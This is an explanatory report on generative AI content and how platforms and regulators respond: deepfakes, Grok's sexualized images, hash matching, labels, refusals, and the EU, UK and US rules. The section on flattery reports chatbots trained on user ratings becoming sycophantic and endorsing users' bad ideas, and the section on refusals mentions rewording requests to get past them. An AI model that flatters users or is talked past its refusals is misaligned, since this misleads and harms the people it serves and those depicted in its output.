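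The main reason seems to have been cost. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. TikTok's users film their own videos, so the company doesn't pay to make most of its material, but OpenAI had to pay for the computing behind every clip, even those nobody watched. This disadvantage will shrink as generating video gets cheaper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had seen how well an ordinary video feed could hold attention. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours.

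The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes efforts to bring the app back, but in mid-October Siegler (2026) wrote in *Meta Back at the AI Frontier • Sora as a Startup* that it was "not back yet". It is unclear whether Vibes has found a lasting audience. Neither app is a full test of software that both makes and ranks posts, because people still decided what most of the videos should show. In a full test, the software would generate each viewer's next video based on how long they had watched the last one.

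### Flattery in a private chat

A chatbot can learn to please people without any social network. Its developer asks people which of two answers they prefer, or counts how often they click a thumbs-up button, and trains the model to write more of what they liked. If people prefer answers that agree with them to answers that correct them, the model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported a user's mistaken view over a correct one.

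In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened other training that kept flattery in check.

As with the Twitter feed based on stated preferences, asking people what they like doesn't fully solve the problems of engagement-based ranking. Flattery in a private chat may also be harder to notice than a fake image on a public page. Some Facebook users recognised the AI images and posted warnings in the comments, but when a chatbot praises someone's foolish plan, nobody else sees the conversation.

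### Slop buttons and filters

Plenty of generated content is harmless. Someone writing in a second language may use a chatbot to fix the grammar, and a person who enjoys an AI-generated song loses nothing by listening. LinkedIn encouraged people to write with AI for years by building an AI writing assistant into its post button, but it has since removed the assistant from the button. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a new LinkedIn button for flagging AI slop, and a LinkedIn executive pointed out that many people use AI to refine their own thoughts. A later Fortune article (2026) reported that users had clicked the flagging button at least a million times by late August.

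Listeners are divided too. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% couldn't tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one in a blind test. Yet 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Many of them must object to how the music was made, or to who gets paid for it, rather than to how it sounds. Deezer plans to let users hide such tracks from search results by the end of 2026.

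Deezer is also deleting AI tracks that fraudsters have used or that nobody has streamed for at least six months. Spotify said in July that it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in a year, though some of them may not have been AI-generated. Removing tracks that nobody plays can greatly reduce the amount of AI music on a service without changing what people hear.

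## Do the safeguards built for social media work on generated content?

Platforms designed most of their safeguards for material that one person uploads and others copy. They now have to apply those safeguards to pictures generated moments earlier, while governments impose new duties on the companies whose software makes the pictures.

### Matching known images

A platform can recognise a banned picture by its fingerprint, or hash. In a simple version, software shrinks the picture to 64 squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. Adding a logo changes only a few of the 64 digits, so the platform might treat two pictures as the same if no more than ten digits differ. If the digits were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 of them, and would differ in ten or fewer only about once in 100 million comparisons. Real systems use longer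 fingerprints because they check each upload against a great many known images.

Matching therefore raises far fewer false alarms than software that has to judge what a picture shows. But it can't detect new pictures, such as Grok's pictures of women in bikinis, because there is nothing to match them against. Once somebody has identified a fake, the platform can use matching to block further copies.

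Fingerprint matching helps famous people more than private ones. Meta used news reports to help decide which images to add to its bank of fingerprints, according to Neowin's *Meta should improve safety mechanisms for the victims of explicit AI deepfakes*, and newspapers don't usually report on a fake nude of an ordinary schoolgirl. Victims can also submit fingerprints themselves. Adults can use StopNCII, which makes the fingerprint on the victim's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms. NCMEC runs a similar service for under-18s. But the victim needs a copy of the picture, and a girl who has only heard that boys are passing one round may not have it.

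On 16 November 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom announced stricter rules in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The rules require more sites, including pornography services, to use hash matching, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. This should stop more copies of known abuse images, including AI-generated ones that analysts have already recorded, but newly generated images will still get through.

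### Reports and appeals

When software misses a fake, the platform depends on users to report it. In November 2025 someone posted a fake video on Facebook in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to say refugees were welcome even if they raped women. She and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems didn't send it to a human reviewer, and no human looked at their appeals either. The second person then went to the Oversight Board, a panel Meta set up to review its decisions on individual posts. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) records that Meta still wanted to keep the video up after the Board raised it.

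Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Meta read the video as accusing some refugees, not all. It thought the video was probably meant as comedy and didn't need an AI label. Its rule against unwanted manipulated images protects private adults but not public figures.

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. A majority thought it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed views, and that political speech deserved more protection. The Board therefore ordered the removal because of what the video said about refugees. If the fake councillor had said something equally damaging about taxes, the majority's reasoning would probably have led to a label instead.

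The Oversight Board also ruled that day on a doctored news interview with a young Muslim health campaigner. The altered version showed her giving fitness advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company had left the video up because its rule on manipulated images didn't cover invented actions. The Board had criticised a similar gap in 2024, in a case about an altered video of Joe Biden. Meta's separate policy on manipulated media then covered invented words but not invented actions.

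The Oversight Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for the rise of AI-generated content (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It made nine recommendations across the two cases and gave Meta 60 days, until mid-November, to respond. It wanted heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive fakes. It also asked Meta to prioritise AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). That would have helped the councillor only if Meta's software had recognised the video as AI.

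Meta must follow the rulings on the two videos but can reject the recommendations. The ruling on the councillor's video, which came with an album that had drawn just over 5,000 views, took ten months. A process this slow can expose bad rules but does little to help the person in the video.

Human review doesn't always help either. In its 2025 case on a fake celebrity advert, the Oversight Board found that ordinary reviewers lacked the authority to enforce Meta's ban on such adverts, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*. The Board thought Meta was probably leaving up a lot of scams to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements.

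### Labels and hidden marks

Labelling a fake leaves it online but tells people what it is. The company that made the file can attach a signed record of where it came from, called a content credential. It can also mark the picture or sound with a hidden watermark that software can detect. The platform then has to read the credential or watermark and show users a label.

Each step can fail. A screenshot usually loses the signed record, and someone running a freely available model on their own computer can often switch off the watermark. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that content is real, but people who get used to seeing labels may take an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

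Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark the output of new generative systems in a machine-readable way. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule applies only as far as marking is technically feasible, and it exempts tools that only help with standard editing.

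This should mean that more files arrive with a mark, but platforms still have to display it. The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta to do so, including in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* and in a June 2026 ruling on a sexualized deepfake. In the councillor's case, some Board members argued for removing the video partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice.

Labels suit fakes that have to deceive people, so they do much less for a woman in a fabricated sexual image.

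### Refusals

Refusing a request is the only safeguard that prevents a picture from being made. Developers can train a model to refuse, and they can add filters that check both the request and the finished picture. After X changed its rules, Grok's public account ignored most requests for bikini pictures, so X could have refused many of these requests from the start.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million at the end of the year. That is about 28 million users per person on a team of three, compared with 1.8 million for each of Facebook's Burmese-speaking moderators in 2015. The comparison is partly unfair because a moderator has to read posts one by one, while a single good filter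 works for every user, but this also makes the lack of such a filter harder to excuse.

People can get around a refusal by rewording the request until it succeeds or by switching to a model without filters, as most makers of the sexual fakes on 4chan did. A refusal by Grok would still have mattered, because many people who joined in on X probably wouldn't have bothered to install another tool.

### The Digital Services Act and Grok

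The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for risks in their own services, publish their assessments and reduce the risks they find. X therefore had a legal duty to consider risks before it launched the editing feature in December 2025. Vergnolle examined the three annual reports X had produced and found that X had not assessed Grok in any of them and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk" in one.

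Vergnolle distinguishes three versions of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. X might argue that Grok is a separate product, but if a platform can decide for itself which of its products to assess, it can easily avoid the duty. The European Commission is investigating X and could settle this point, but it had not finished by early December 2026.

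### Europe's ban on nudify tools

On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers tools built for these purposes. It also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system in order to make such material.

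The wording may not cover much of what happened on X. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini doesn't show her intimate parts in the usual sense, however humiliating she finds it. Jarovsky also points to a clause that exempts edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines that could clarify which images are covered.

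Companies that break the EU's ban on AI nudification apps face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep people from finding the tools. Working through these services may achieve more than pursuing the makers one by one, because a nudify site can quickly change its name but still needs customers to find it.

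On the first afternoon of the EU's ban on AI nudification, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online there (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but even if the EU fully blocked all ten sites, about five sixths of their traffic would remain.

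### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexualized pictures made with Grok. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom was still issuing updates on the case nine months later. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that X had become quicker at reviewing reports of suspected hate and terror posts, but that Ofcom still doubted how well X removed the illegal ones.

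On 9 September Ofcom (2026) also warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These duties have only just begun to take effect, so it is too early to know whether they reduce the number of victims.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms must also remove copies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and the FTC promptly sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims can complain about platforms that miss the deadline.

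A 48-hour deadline is much faster than most victims could expect before, but it would not have contained the Grok episode. At the rate campaigners estimated, Grok posted more than half a million sexualized images every two days. Each woman would also have had to discover her picture before the 48 hours began.

In September the FTC also asked for public comments on whether to act against advertising systems that help impersonation scammers find victims. Such a rule could address the problem in Meta's ad system, which showed more scam ads to people who had clicked on one.

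### Whose picture is it?

Section 230, the US law that protected Facebook in the Rohingya case, covers information that someone else provides. Facebook chose which posts to show, but its users had written them. Grok's users typed the requests and often chose the photos, but the model produced the new pictures.

The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating a piece of content as a provider of it, so the company behind the model probably has no immunity for the model's output. The model writes the sentences itself, and it draws the body when a user types a few words about a bikini. That weakens any argument by the company that the user decided what to make and the model only carried out the order, as a word processor does.

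Several people are suing Elon Musk's company xAI over Grok's pictures, so courts may have to decide whether the company has immunity. Even without immunity, xAI would be liable only if the plaintiffs proved that it broke some other law. Techdirt reports that xAI has itself sued a user, and that police have arrested people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them.

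### Age limits

Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social platforms. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a limit of 15, and Denmark had already announced a similar plan. In the United States, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, who accused it of knowingly hooking children on Facebook and Instagram. Davy (2026) says in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act* that the settlement's safety requirements resemble laws in about half the states.

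Age limits for social media are poorly suited to generated content. Australia's limit covers services that let users interact with each other, which a chatbot generally doesn't do. It also exempts messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where the Spanish schoolboys shared their fakes. The limit may protect some children from ads for nudify apps, but a boy who finds such an app can still use it on a classmate's photo.

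### How long did the rules take?

People who say regulators are as slow to act on generative AI as they were on social media seldom measure the delay. The table compares the date of the first clear warning of a harm with the date of the first major rule that put duties on companies.

| Harm | Warning | Rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook | 2013 | EU risk duties, August 2023 | About 10 years |
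| Hate posts about refugees in Germany | 2015 | German removal law, January 2018 | 2 to 3 years |
| Sexual deepfakes | Late 2017 | US removal duty, May 2026 | About 8½ years |
| Nudify apps | June 2019 | EU ban, December 2026 | About 7½ years |
| Sexualized pictures from Grok | December 2025 | EU ban, December 2026 | 11 months |

The actual delay is longer than the first row shows, since the European rule doesn't protect anyone in Myanmar. But some governments acted against individuals much sooner. In 2019, Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, less than two years after they appeared.

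For sexual deepfakes, the claim is largely right. Lawmakers had years of warnings and left the companies alone until millions of people had seen the results. But lawmakers can move quickly when a scandal makes the harm obvious, as they did in the 11 months after Grok and as Germany did after 2015. The EU's risk rules had been in force for more than two years when X launched the feature, so slow enforcement and X's failure to comply did more damage there than the lack of a law.

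A long delay before legislating isn't always a mistake. Deepfakes didn't wreck the 2024 elections, despite warnings that they would, and a hurried law against them would have restricted satire.

### Advice from the platforms' history

*Position*, a version of Appel's paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, draws four recommendations from the regulation of social media. The first is to counter actual and perceived political bias through transparency, oversight boards, access for researchers and public input. The second is to address specific concerns, such as young people's well-being and election integrity, and invest in safety teams. The third is to support research that uses large datasets to study society, and the fourth is to take a more global view.

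Grok is a reason to invest in safety teams, and Facebook's neglect of Burmese shows why that work should extend beyond rich countries. Access for researchers may matter most in the long run, because outsiders can't otherwise count the pictures people make in a private app. An oversight board looks less promising given Meta's record, unless the company has to follow the board's general advice as well as its rulings on single posts.

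### What could go wrong

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove first and check later, because a platform risks a penalty if it misses the deadline but is protected if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. Somebody could exploit this to get rid of an embarrassing news photo. Removing fake nudes quickly is probably worth some mistaken removals, but a right of appeal for the person who posted the picture would reduce the harm they do.

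Bans on tools raise a similar problem. Minnesota has passed its own law against nudification technology, and xAI has sued to block it. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who does not defend Grok's pictures, argued in July 2026 that the law is so broad that it clearly violates the constitutional right to free speech.

Stricter duties to search for illegal images can help offenders. US prosecutors can use what a platform finds because the company searched voluntarily. If the government orders the search, a defendant can argue that the police needed a warrant. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn warns that an FTC settlement over blocking abuse material has created this risk. Age checks raise a different privacy problem, because adults may have to prove their age too.

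Small services worry about the expense of complying. Large platforms already have hash matching, but a forum run by volunteers may find it easier to close than to comply. The EU limits fines for small companies to a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that broke the nudification ban could therefore be fined at most 7% of turnover, or €140,000, rather than €35 million.

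Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it hasn't vigorously enforced the old ones. That argument is strong for the platform X but weaker for nudify sites, because the duty to assess risks applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the ten leading sites together drew only a little over 6 million visits from there in October. The EU ban on AI nudification tools does cover these sites, but it still has to be enforced. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce it.
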